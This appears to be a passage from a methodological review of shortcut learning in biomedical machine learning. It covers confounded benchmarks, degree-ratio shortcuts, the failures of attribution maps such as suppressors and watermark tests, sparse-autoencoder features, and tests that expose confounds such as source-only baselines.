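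Cell count is a legitimate predictor in a growth test because it is close to what the test measures. Using it becomes a problem when the test is meant to measure something more specific. One test in another benchmark aimed to find compounds that switch on *BRCA1*, a gene involved in repairing DNA, and the best published models reached an AUROC of 0.77 on it. Seal and colleagues got 0.76 from the cell count after reversing its direction, so that low counts meant "inactive". A researcher interpreting the important image features could easily have mistaken signs of dying cells for signs of DNA repair. Most public Cell Painting data come from a single dose, usually 10 micromolar. That choice matters because, in a larger set of compounds tested at many doses, the cells' appearance changed at about a tenth of the dose that killed them.

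A batch effect does not explain the cell count's success, because active compounds lowered the average count on 88% of the 402 plates of cells and the benchmark labels came from separate experiments. The larger models' equal score also does not mean that they were only counting cells. On a third benchmark, the cell-count model and a model with all the features agreed on only about half of the active compounds they correctly identified. The compounds that only the full model identified had 1,175 different scaffolds, compared with 528 for those that only the cell-count model identified.

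To see what features other than cell count add, Seal and colleagues assembled 24 tests of activity against specific proteins, after filtering out tests dominated by cell death. The full Cell Painting features gave an average balanced accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.52 for cell count alone, which is barely above chance. The images contain information about specific mechanisms, but the older benchmarks were a poor way to show it.

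### Molecules and proteins with one-sided records

Databases of drug–protein pairs contain an even simpler cue. Let k⁺ be the number of recorded partners that bind a given protein or molecule, and k⁻ the number that do not. The degree ratio is the share of positive records:

ρ = k⁺ / (k⁺ + k⁻)

Suppose protein P has 90 binders and 10 non-binders in a dataset, and protein Q has 10 binders and 90 non-binders. The whole dataset is balanced, with 100 of each. A model that ignores the molecule and scores every pair with P high and every pair with Q low has an AUROC of 0.90. The proteins play the same role as the two hospitals did, and a random split preserves each protein's imbalance.

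Real records are even more lopsided. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, examined the data used for DeepPurpose, a family of networks that predict binding from a molecule's chemical formula and a protein's sequence. Of 10,416 molecules, 3,084 had only positive records, 6,539 had only negative ones, and 793 had both. Proteins with many records also tended to have tighter binders. One likely reason is that laboratories keep returning to proteins for which they have already found a good compound.

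Chatterjee and colleagues compared DeepPurpose with a statistical model that used only the counts of positives and negatives for each protein and molecule, and both had an AUROC of 0.86. When neither the protein nor the molecule had appeared in training, the count-only model fell to 0.50 because it had no counts to use, and DeepPurpose fell to 0.61. The team then shuffled the formulas among the molecules and the sequences among the proteins, but kept each one's positives and negatives in place. DeepPurpose still scored 0.84 when trained on the shuffled data, so it had evidently used formulas and sequences mostly as identifiers.

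Testing only on unfamiliar proteins and molecules uses up a lot of data, and it doesn't work for models that need the network of known links. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) instead build test sets in which every entity appears about equally often among the positives and the negatives. In the example, P and Q would each have as many binders as non-binders, and the protein-only model's score would drop from 0.90 to 0.50.

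They applied this to predicting which drugs act on which proteins, which drug pairs reinforce each other, and which viruses infect which bacteria. On ordinary tests, degree ratios alone predicted about as well as complex models, and for drugs and proteins, the protein's ratio alone was enough. On the balanced tests, these baselines fell close to chance, and a leading drug–protein model dropped towards their level. The drop was smaller for drug pairs, where laboratories had measured the negatives. In the drug–protein data, every pair without a known interaction counted as negative, so a high ratio may partly reflect how much the protein had been studied.

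The shortcut also affected which features looked important. To predict which viruses infect *E. coli*, Ahmadian and colleagues trained one network conventionally and another on a changing series of balanced datasets, then compared their SHAP values. The conventional network gave more weight to virus proteins that few viruses have, which can identify individual viruses. The network trained on balanced data gave more weight to bacterial proteins, including a larger share involved in building the cell surface, where viruses attach. That agrees with known biology, though such agreement can also make a model look better than it is.

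A degree ratio can reflect real biology, since some proteins do bind many kinds of molecule. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore recommend using their balanced test in addition to the ordinary one. The addition matters for a protein with a low ratio, because a model that relies on the ratio will rank all of that protein's candidate drugs low. The few that do bind may be the ones the researcher wants to find.

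### Holding out the laboratory

Blevins and Quigley recommend that benchmark builders record where each measurement came from, report how well the source alone predicts the label, and keep each author's or laboratory's data together when splitting the dataset. A source-only baseline can show that the source explains little of a model's performance. Jablonka's bibliographic model guessed authors, journals and years but could not predict battery capacity from them, so a model that predicted capacity well would be relying little on that information. But when the baseline matches the full model, as when authors predicted the label as well as chemical fingerprints did, the full model could be relying on either the chemistry or the source.

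A source-aware split can go further, as holding out whole clades does for bacteria. *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (2025) describes one for models that predict chemical reactions. The method links authors to their documents and documents to the reactions they report, then holds out some authors, some documents by the remaining authors, and some reactions from the remaining documents. This produces three test sets of 100,000 reactions each and a training set of one million.

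Comparing the three scores can show where the shortcut comes from. A model that does worse on new documents than on new reactions from documents in the training data has benefited from training on reactions reported together. A further drop on new authors suggests that it has also benefited from training on other work by the same chemists. As with tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, the drop might also occur without a shortcut, since new authors may work on unfamiliar chemistry.

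A good score on a held-out test can also mislead. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues examined tests that held out whole kinds of chemistry or crystal symmetry. Many models, including simple ones, did surprisingly well, but most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data already covered well. Splitting the data by author is no safer. If two competing laboratories work on the same protein, holding out one laboratory's molecules leaves close relatives of them in the training set.

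## Why attribution maps can present artifacts as findings

A grouped split can reveal that a model's performance depends on where the data came from, but it does not identify the features responsible. Researchers usually look for those features with an attribution map, which for non-image data is often a ranked list of genes, microbes or chemical groups. At best, a map describes the model. To make a claim about nature, a researcher must also argue that the highlighted feature is connected to the label and that the connection would hold if the data were collected another way. Some maps do not even describe the model, because of how the methods compute them.

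### How the main methods work

The simplest map uses the gradient. If a model turns an input x into an output f(x), feature i gets the score

∂f / ∂x_i

which measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. This can miss an important feature. Suppose the output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays level, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature produced the whole output.

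Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black picture, and moving to the actual input in small steps. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Expected gradients, the method behind the COVID-19 maps, averages this calculation over many baselines.

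Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, passes the output back through the layers in shares. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* gives the rule:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, and z_ij is the amount unit i contributed to unit j. If two units contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. Versions of the method differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions.

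Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n features, and v(S) is the output one would expect from the model if one knew only the features in the set S. Feature i gets

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time in random order and averaging the jump in the expected output when feature i's turn comes. Since n features form 2ⁿ sets, programs such as SHAP approximate the sum. Analysts must also decide how to fill in the unknown features. They can draw values from the whole dataset, or only from cases that agree with the known features.

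### Weight on a feature unrelated to the label

All these methods can give a high score to a feature that has no relation to the label, even when the model is perfect. Suppose a laboratory tests blood for a protein, and let y be 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the others. The instrument's reading, x1, includes a background glow s, which varies from sample to sample and has nothing to do with the protein. The instrument also reads an empty spot beside the sample, which gives the glow alone, x2:

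x1 = y + s

x2 = s

y = x1 − x2

A model that subtracts x2 from x1 is always right, so it gives the two features the weights 1 and −1. Suppose also that half the patients have the protein and that the glow takes each whole value from 0 to 10 equally often. The AUROC is then 0.59 for the reading alone, 0.50 for the empty spot alone and 1 for both together. For a patient with the protein and a glow of 7, so that x1 = 8 and x2 = 7, the methods give these scores:

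| Method | Reading x1 | Empty spot x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0, or relevance propagation | 8 | −7 |
| Shapley values, unknown features drawn from all patients | 2.5 | −2 |
| Shapley values, unknown features drawn from matching patients | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row gives the two features equal credit. A reading of 8 could come from a patient with the protein and a glow of 7, or from a patient with no protein and a glow of 8. Neither the reading nor the empty spot is enough on its own to tell whether the patient has the protein, but the two together are.

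The empty spot is a suppressor, an input that is unrelated to the label but that a model uses to cancel noise in another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues work through the same example with the sign reversed in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). They list gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and SHAP among the many methods that give suppressors weight. Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model that adjusts for age predicts better, and age then appears on the attribution map. A researcher could easily mistake age for a risk factor, even though the disease is equally common at every age.

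That report would be wrong even though the model had no shortcut. A grouped split would not reveal the error, because the adjustment also works in other hospitals. The usual check on a map is to remove a highlighted feature and see whether performance drops. This would seem to support the report, because the AUROC in the example falls from 1 to 0.59 without the empty spot.

Statisticians explain the effect with the causal diagram, where the reading is a collider because both the protein and the glow influence it. Two unrelated causes of a collider become linked among cases with the same collider value. Among patients with a reading of 8, those with a glow of 7 have the protein and those with a glow of 8 do not. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and this collider bias as two descriptions of the same phenomenon.

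One remedy is to test whether each highlighted feature has any association with the label by itself. For a linear model, Haufe and colleagues recommend the Pattern method, which for a single output replaces the weight with

a_i = Cov(x_i, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

Testing features one at a time gives 1 for the reading and 0 for the empty spot, but it misses real effects that depend on combinations. Suppose that half the population carries one variant, that half carries another independently of the first, and that a disease occurs only in people who carry exactly one of the two. Each variant is then as frequent in sick people as in healthy ones. *cc-Shapley* makes this objection to one-at-a-time scores in general.

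The association test also fails to remove confounds, because a hospital's mark on an X-ray is associated with the diagnosis. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that attribution methods do not distinguish confounds from suppressors. A developer should stop a model from relying on a confound such as the hospital's mark, but should keep a suppressor such as the reading of the empty spot, because removing it would ruin a good test.

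### Maps that copy the picture

Some attribution maps for images hardly depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another starting at the output, and redrawing the maps at each stage. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change even when every weight was random.

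After the team had randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map for a picture of a bird still showed the bird's outline. The ranking of the signed scores, however, lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so a computer could detect the change even though a person looking at the map might not. The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by x_i − x′_i. With a black baseline, a dark pixel therefore scores about zero whatever the network has learned, and the map takes on the shape of the picture.

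Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training pictures. The networks memorised the false labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Integrated-gradients maps from networks trained this way on handwritten digits still traced the digits. The team compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training, and found them strikingly similar. A map that depends on the network's weights can pass these tests and still highlight the wrong features.

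### The watermark experiment

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model relies on a watermark when an attribution map highlights it. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark at a fixed place in the upper part of the picture. In the balanced version, half the dogs and half the cats carried it, so it gave no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random initializations, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the average AUROC.

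| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures had learned a shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 on confounded pictures to 0.79 on balanced ones, where the watermark no longer went with dogs. They had also learned something about the animals, because a model that used only the watermark to identify dogs would score 0.80 on the confounded pictures and 0.50 on the balanced ones.

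Clark and colleagues then drew maps of each test picture with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods. They ignored the signs of the scores and measured

relative importance = average score inside the watermark's area / average score over the whole picture

This ratio was typically about 2 for pictures with a watermark and about 1 for those without, whichever version the network had trained on. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, the ratio should have been much higher for the networks that used the watermark as a clue. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained (R², as a percentage).

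| Method | Watermark present or absent in the test picture | Training on confounded or balanced pictures | Training on balanced pictures or pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| Relevance propagation, ε version | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| Relevance propagation, αβ version | 54% | 3% | 17% |

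Someone looking for a shortcut needs to know whether the watermark was informative in training, but that explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's importance. Its presence in the picture explained at least 45%. Training mattered more in another respect, because the networks that had never encountered a watermark gave it the most importance. Some of that importance may be accurate, since those networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded pictures, so the unfamiliar watermark evidently disturbed them. But a reader who took the highlighted watermark as a sign that these networks had learned a shortcut would have been wrong.

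To find out why the methods gave the watermark importance, the team stored the same pictures with inverted pixel values, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The networks classified the animals about as well as before. Gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and integrated gradients did so for the networks that had trained with watermarks. The maps from these methods therefore depended partly on an arbitrary choice about how to store brightness. Deconvolution and the αβ version of relevance propagation still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests that they respond to sharp edges.

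A companion experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, the team darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version had an AUROC of 0.97 on pictures with the same confound and 0.64 when brightness no longer correlated with class. Most attribution methods assigned importance to lightness based on the brightness of the test picture, regardless of how the network was trained. Deconvolution was the exception, giving lightness extra importance in darkened and lightened pictures only when the network had learned to use lightness as a clue.

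Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network and left the attribution methods at their default settings. They also ignored the signs of the scores, which may have hidden some differences between networks, since the signed scores were the ones that changed when the weights were randomised in the 2018 tests. Networks trained on confounded pictures did consistently give the watermark slightly more importance than those trained on balanced pictures, but the difference was far too small to see on a single map.

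The results weaken the horse heatmap as evidence, because a conspicuous tag might have stood out on the older classifier's map even if the classifier did not rely on it. The tag's visibility cannot be the whole explanation, since the neural network's map of the same picture highlighted the horse and rider, although the two models had quite different designs. The researchers' edits to the pictures are still good evidence of the shortcut, because they do not depend on any map.

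### Confounds in the expected place

When an attribution map highlights a tag in the corner of a horse picture, the artifact is easy to recognise because the tag is away from the horse. But many confounds cover the area that an expert would examine. Differences in sharpness and contrast between hospitals affect the lungs as much as the edges of an X-ray, and a stain colours a tumour along with the rest of the slide. An attribution map scores locations in an image but does not show which property of a location the model used. If a network recognised the hospital by the contrast of the lung tissue, its map would centre on the lungs, and a radiologist would probably approve of it.

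Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a cue of this kind together with more visible ones. They added a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class in each of their image sets, which were hand X-rays (for estimating bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They counted a network as reliant on a cue if adding it to other pictures switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

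The team then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the hand X-rays with the tag:

| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
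| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it, but they also partly highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that relied on it (0.71). No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

Artifacts are hardest to detect when nobody knows what the cue is and the available images may not contain it, which is the usual situation in research. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced maps with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between networks that relied on the tag and normal networks, so the networks did behave differently. But nothing on the maps pointed to a tag, and an analyst with only one network would have nothing to compare its maps with.

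Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A classifier that relied on a misleading cue received a median rating of 4 from people given no explanation and 3 from people given attribution maps, whether or not they had been warned about such cues. The only group to reject the faulty classifier, with a median of 2, had been warned and given a different tool, concept activation, which measures a model's dependence on a concept the user specifies in advance.

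*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reports more favourable results for some attribution methods. The researchers added tags, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the training chest X-rays from patients with enlarged hearts. They measured what share of the altered pixels fell within the top-scoring 10% of the attribution map. SHAP did extremely well with tags but poorly with the lines. Attri-Net, a network that builds its prediction from its own maps, gave the most balanced results. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artifact.

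Sun and colleagues' conclusion about SHAP is compatible with Clark's result for Gradient SHAP because the two methods work differently. Sun and colleagues' version hides blocks of the picture and records how the prediction changes, while Gradient SHAP multiplies gradients by pixel differences, much as integrated gradients does. The 2022 study by Adebayo's team tested only gradient-based maps. Methods that alter the picture may therefore be better at finding artifacts. But Sun and colleagues knew where the artifact was and scored only pictures in which it switched the prediction, which a researcher with an unknown confound cannot do.

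### How readers judge a map

Experts decide whether a map makes sense before it reaches the public. Haufe and colleagues point out that an expert may reject a correct map because the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, or accept an incorrect one because it agrees with a mistaken belief. The incorrect map then seems to confirm the belief, which makes the next one easier to accept. Haufe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people followed a system's advice whether or not it was correct, and in which explanations did not improve how well people and machines performed together.

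A researcher seeking a discovery learns nothing new from a familiar feature on an attribution map, and an expert has no basis for judging whether an unfamiliar feature is a discovery or an artifact. In the cancer microbiome study, for example, the researchers counted papillomavirus as support for their models but did not count a shrimp virus against them until outside critics pointed it out.

### What worked when maps exposed an artifact

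Maps have nevertheless led researchers to real artifacts, and in those cases the researchers had more to go on than a single map that looked odd. One technique is to examine many maps at once. Lapuschkin's team called theirs spectral relevance analysis:

1. Draw a relevance map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Link each map to the ones most like it, and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups with many links inside and few between them.
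4. Choose the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the smallest values are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 and the next is 0.40, the large jump after the fourth suggests four groups.
5. Have a person inspect a few maps from each group.

The analysis found four groups among the older classifier's maps for horse pictures. Maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and maps in another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding scene. The remaining two groups highlighted the photographer's tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. These groups showed that the classifier regularly relied on the tag, which a person who checked only a few maps might have dismissed as an oddity. The same analysis exposed the neural network's reliance on the padding around aeroplane pictures.

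Clustering does not solve the problem of conspicuous features. When Clark and colleagues looked for the main pattern shared by the maps of watermarked pictures, the watermark was clearly visible in it for every training version and every method. A group of maps that highlight a watermark could therefore form even for a network that never learned to use watermarks. Finding out whether a network uses the feature still requires editing the pictures, as the team did with the aeroplane padding.

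Knowing an artifact's signature also helps. Researchers could recognise Tn5's motif in their networks' scores because they already knew which sequences the enzyme prefers, and the PISA maps worked because an enzyme acts only on nearby bases. DNA may also suit attribution better than photographs do, because networks receive each base as a code in which no letter has a larger value than another. This encoding would avoid the effect that pixel brightness has in images, but not the effect of suppressors.

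Comparing models also helps. The tag stood out on the horse pictures because a second model with the same score had a quite different map, and the enzyme's motifs disappeared from the corrected network but not from the uncorrected one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to the 2022 tests by Adebayo's team, arguing that some methods may detect unknown cues after all. It scores explanations of models that do and do not rely on a spurious cue. Comparing models requires one known to be free of the confound, and many pictures, because the difference between Clark's confounded and balanced networks was so small.

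### Features inside biological models

Some researchers now look for artifacts inside the model instead of mapping its input. A large network describes each image or cell with a list of several hundred numbers, and each number usually mixes several properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which most entries are zero, in the hope that each remaining entry, called a feature, stands for one property. If z is the original list, h the longer one and ẑ the attempt to rebuild z from h, training minimises

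‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the list, and the second penalises large or numerous entries in h.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, applied this to a model pretrained on tissue slides, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,840 features. They had two images of each of 8,141 spots of prostate tissue, made with different scanners. Because the tissue was the same, any consistent difference had to come from the scanning. They trained a simple classifier to tell the scanners apart from the features, and treated the features with the most weight as scanner-specific. They then set those features to zero and trained a second classifier, on one scanner's images, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

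Setting 256 features to zero raised the average AUROC on the two familiar scanners from the original model's 0.684 to 0.696, but the autoencoder alone had already raised it to 0.693. On four kinds of tissue preparation or scanning not seen in training, removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features worked best. It raised the average from 0.614 to 0.622, though it made predictions worse for thin slices. These gains are small and come from one pretrained model. That the remaining 340 features were enough suggests either that most features carry traces of the scanner or that the information about relapse is highly redundant.

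In the images that activated them most strongly, the scanner-specific features often responded to the same tissue regions in both scans of a spot, though some also responded to the empty background. A pathologist looking at those regions would have seen ordinary tissue and could have given the feature a biological name. The paired scans identified these features as scanner-specific, and visual inspection alone would probably have missed many of them.

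*Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* interprets features as biological concepts because they correlate with counts of different cell types. This interpretation calls for caution because slides from different hospitals can contain different mixtures of cells, so a feature that tracks the hospital could show the same correlation. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that simple classifiers could identify the source of a piece of tissue from the internal representations of every pathology model tested, and that adjusting the stain colours reduced this hospital signature only slightly.

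Single-cell models, which learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells, show the same mixture. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found both biological and technical signals among the features of three such models, scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. It reports that altering some features could reduce technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. A feature that describes a cell type only as one group of laboratories measured it is partly a batch effect. The paper's preprint reports that many features represented a cell type in several studies but often failed to unify it into one general representation.

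*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) provides a larger catalogue, covering all 18 layers of Geneformer. Of its 82,525 active features, 43,241 (52%) matched at least one entry in five databases of known gene functions and relationships. A match means that the genes behind a feature share an annotation more often than expected by chance. This is a systematic version of the expert's judgement that a map looks right. It does not show that the model has learned how one gene controls another, and the paper's title describes the regulatory logic as "minimal". The features came from 2,000 untreated cells of one leukaemia line in a single dataset, so they cannot show which features would change if another laboratory had measured the cells.

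## Tests that expose a confound

Changing the data and seeing how the score changes can often show that a model relies on a confound, which an attribution map alone cannot do. Seven tests use this approach, and the simplest needs only a spreadsheet, while the most laborious requires training the model hundreds of times. Any of them can miss a confound, and some can flag one that isn't there.

The invented hospitals A and B, with 400 and 20 sick patients per thousand, can illustrate the tests. Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 70% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Three models take these scans as input.

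- The marks-only model detects the scanner marks and misses the shadow. Its AUROC is 0.79, as before.
- The shadow-only model detects the shadow and misses the marks. Its AUROC is 0.70.
- The mixed model detects both. It ranks every patient from A above every patient from B, and within each hospital it ranks patients with the shadow above the others.

The mixed model correctly ranks all 392,000 pairs with the sick patient at A and the healthy one at B. For the 259,600 pairs in which both patients are at the same hospital, it gets 70% credit by using the shadow. Its AUROC is (392,000 + 0.70 × 259,600) / 663,600, or 0.86, the highest of the three.

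### Tabulating the label against the records

The researcher lists the site, date, device, batch, lineage and published source of every sample, then counts how often each label occurs at each site, on each date, and so on. For the two hospitals, the table would show that 40% of patients were sick at one and 2% at the other. An empty cell is worse, because it means that a source has only one label, as with the COVID-19 detectors. *Confound-leakage*, a paper on adjusting for confounds, advises measuring how strongly each confound correlates with the label and with each input feature.

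Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that tumour status was confounded with source in the most popular public collection of brain-tumour MRI scans. Its builder had merged three older collections, taking the scans without tumours from one and the scans with tumours from the other two. The documentation listed all three sources.

A table showing that each variable is balanced across classes doesn't rule out a confound, because two variables can predict the label together even when neither does alone. Suppose a clinic scans sick patients on machine 1 in the morning and machine 2 in the afternoon, and healthy patients the other way round. Each machine and each half of the day can then have equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, but machine and time together determine the diagnosis.

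The table also covers only what somebody recorded. *It's easy to fool yourself* (Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes two biomedical projects whose models performed well. In one, the team traced the problem to systematic errors in how the experiment had generated the data, and in the other to a source of signal unrelated to the task. Public copies of a dataset often leave out its records. The brain-tumour collection had no patient identifiers, so Vangala's team recovered some by matching the images to one of the original releases, where 3,064 slices came from only 233 patients.

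### Predicting the source from the input

To check whether the input reveals its source, researchers train a classifier to predict the hospital, device or batch from the same input the model receives.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested whether the scanning site could be predicted from very low-resolution brain scans. The scans came from six of the sites that contributed to ABIDE, a collection for autism research, and were shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 blocks, too coarse to show much anatomy. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions of the site scored 0.95, or about 96% accuracy averaged over the sites. Predictions of the person's sex from the same images scored 0.33.

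Many researchers test whether a confound can be predicted from a network's internal representation instead of from the raw input. They then also need to run the test on a copy of the network with random weights. For a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, predicting site from the representation gave a score of 0.948. Rahbar repeated the test on a copy with random weights and got 0.956. The site information was already in the scans and passed through the network, so pretraining had not taught it to recognise sites.

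A model may also contain information that it never uses. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They compared networks whose inner layers could be used to predict a patient's age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The networks' performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age when sick and healthy patients in the training data had the same age distribution, and by 47% when the sick patients were about 11 years older on average. How well a network encoded age therefore did not indicate whether age distorted its diagnoses.

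Brown and colleagues tested whether networks used age information in their diagnoses by changing how much of it the networks contained. They gave each network a second task, predicting age, and either strengthened that task's influence on training or reversed it, so that the network tended to discard age. If the gap between young and old patients grows and shrinks with the amount of age information, the network is taking a shortcut. The fluid detector's gap followed this pattern weakly with the original data and strongly with the skewed data.

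A test that predicts the hospital from a scan can also pick up differences between patients, because hospitals differ in their patients as well as their machines. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found that scanner identity had the highest importance of all the background variables in its models, and warns that this result cannot separate the effect of the equipment from that of the people each site recruited. In the invented hospitals, the shadow appears on 46% of scans from A and 31% of scans from B because A has more sick patients, so the shadow alone identifies the hospital with an AUROC of 0.58. Running the test only on healthy patients would bring the shadow's AUROC back to 0.5 and isolate the scanner marks.

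If the classifier fails to identify the batch, a batch confound is somewhat less likely. But the classifier may have been too simple or had too few examples, and a larger network might still detect differences between batches.

### Scoring the confound alone

For the two hospitals, a confound-only model receives just the hospital's name and scores 0.79. The marks-only model scores the same, so its score is no evidence that it learned anything about the disease. The mixed model scores 0.86, so it must use information beyond the hospital's identity. Of the three models compared with this baseline, only the shadow-only model ignores the confound, yet it scores lower than the baseline, at 0.70. Scoring below the baseline therefore does not prove that a model relies on the confound.

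Vangala and colleagues built a confound-only model from the image files' width and height in pixels, file size and compression settings, none of which describes the brain. The model separated scans with tumours from scans without them with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. ResNet-50, a network common in the published work, reached 0.967, and the best of nine networks reached 0.989.

The networks never received the file properties, because the team had resized every picture to the same grid. The networks could still have used traces that remain after resizing, such as blur and brightness. The comparison therefore shows how well the source predicts the answer, but not how much the networks relied on it. The comparison applies mainly to the yes-or-no question. On the harder task of naming the kind of tumour or its absence, where chance is 0.25, the model using file properties scored 0.652 and the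 best network scored 0.950. Adding a few summaries of overall brightness raised the file-based model's score to 0.830.

The baseline has to be tested on the same data as the model. On a collection of children's chest X-rays, a baseline using file properties scored 0.992 when trained and tested within the training set, but 0.496, which is chance, on the official test set. The confound did not carry over to the official test set, so a high score there cannot come from file properties.

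Other groups have begun to report such baselines, some with very few inputs. The baseline in *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a study of brain tissue slides, used only the number of tiles each slide filled. *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (2026) used nine numbers on the size and resolution of a dental scan to predict statements in the radiologist's report. Simple models could learn something from those nine numbers, while a network with 29 million parameters memorised its 497 training cases and did not generalise to new ones. The dimensions of a scan probably reflect why the dentist ordered it.

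In *Parcel2Progression* (2026), by contrast, a model given only demographic and scanner information diagnosed Alzheimer's disease less well than a model given features of the brain images. Researchers hope for this result, but it covers only the confounds they listed. The image model's advantage could still come from an unlisted confound, as the mixed model's would if the shadow were itself a sign that the image came from a ward's portable machine.

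### Removing the signal

A signal-removed test removes the part of the input that should matter and retrains the model. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) suggests training a cancer detector on the empty background of tissue slides, where it should do badly. If the researchers blanked out the lungs in the scans from A and B, the shadow-only model would fall to 0.50, but the marks-only and mixed models would both score 0.79, which would reveal the confound.

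Retraining matters when a test covers the lungs with a black patch. A model that has never seen such a patch may fail for that reason alone, and its failure would look like evidence that it had relied on the lungs. The patch must also hide the outline of the lungs, which may carry signs of the disease. The rest of the body may carry signs too, so a high score with the lungs covered sometimes reflects unexpected effects of the disease rather than a confound.

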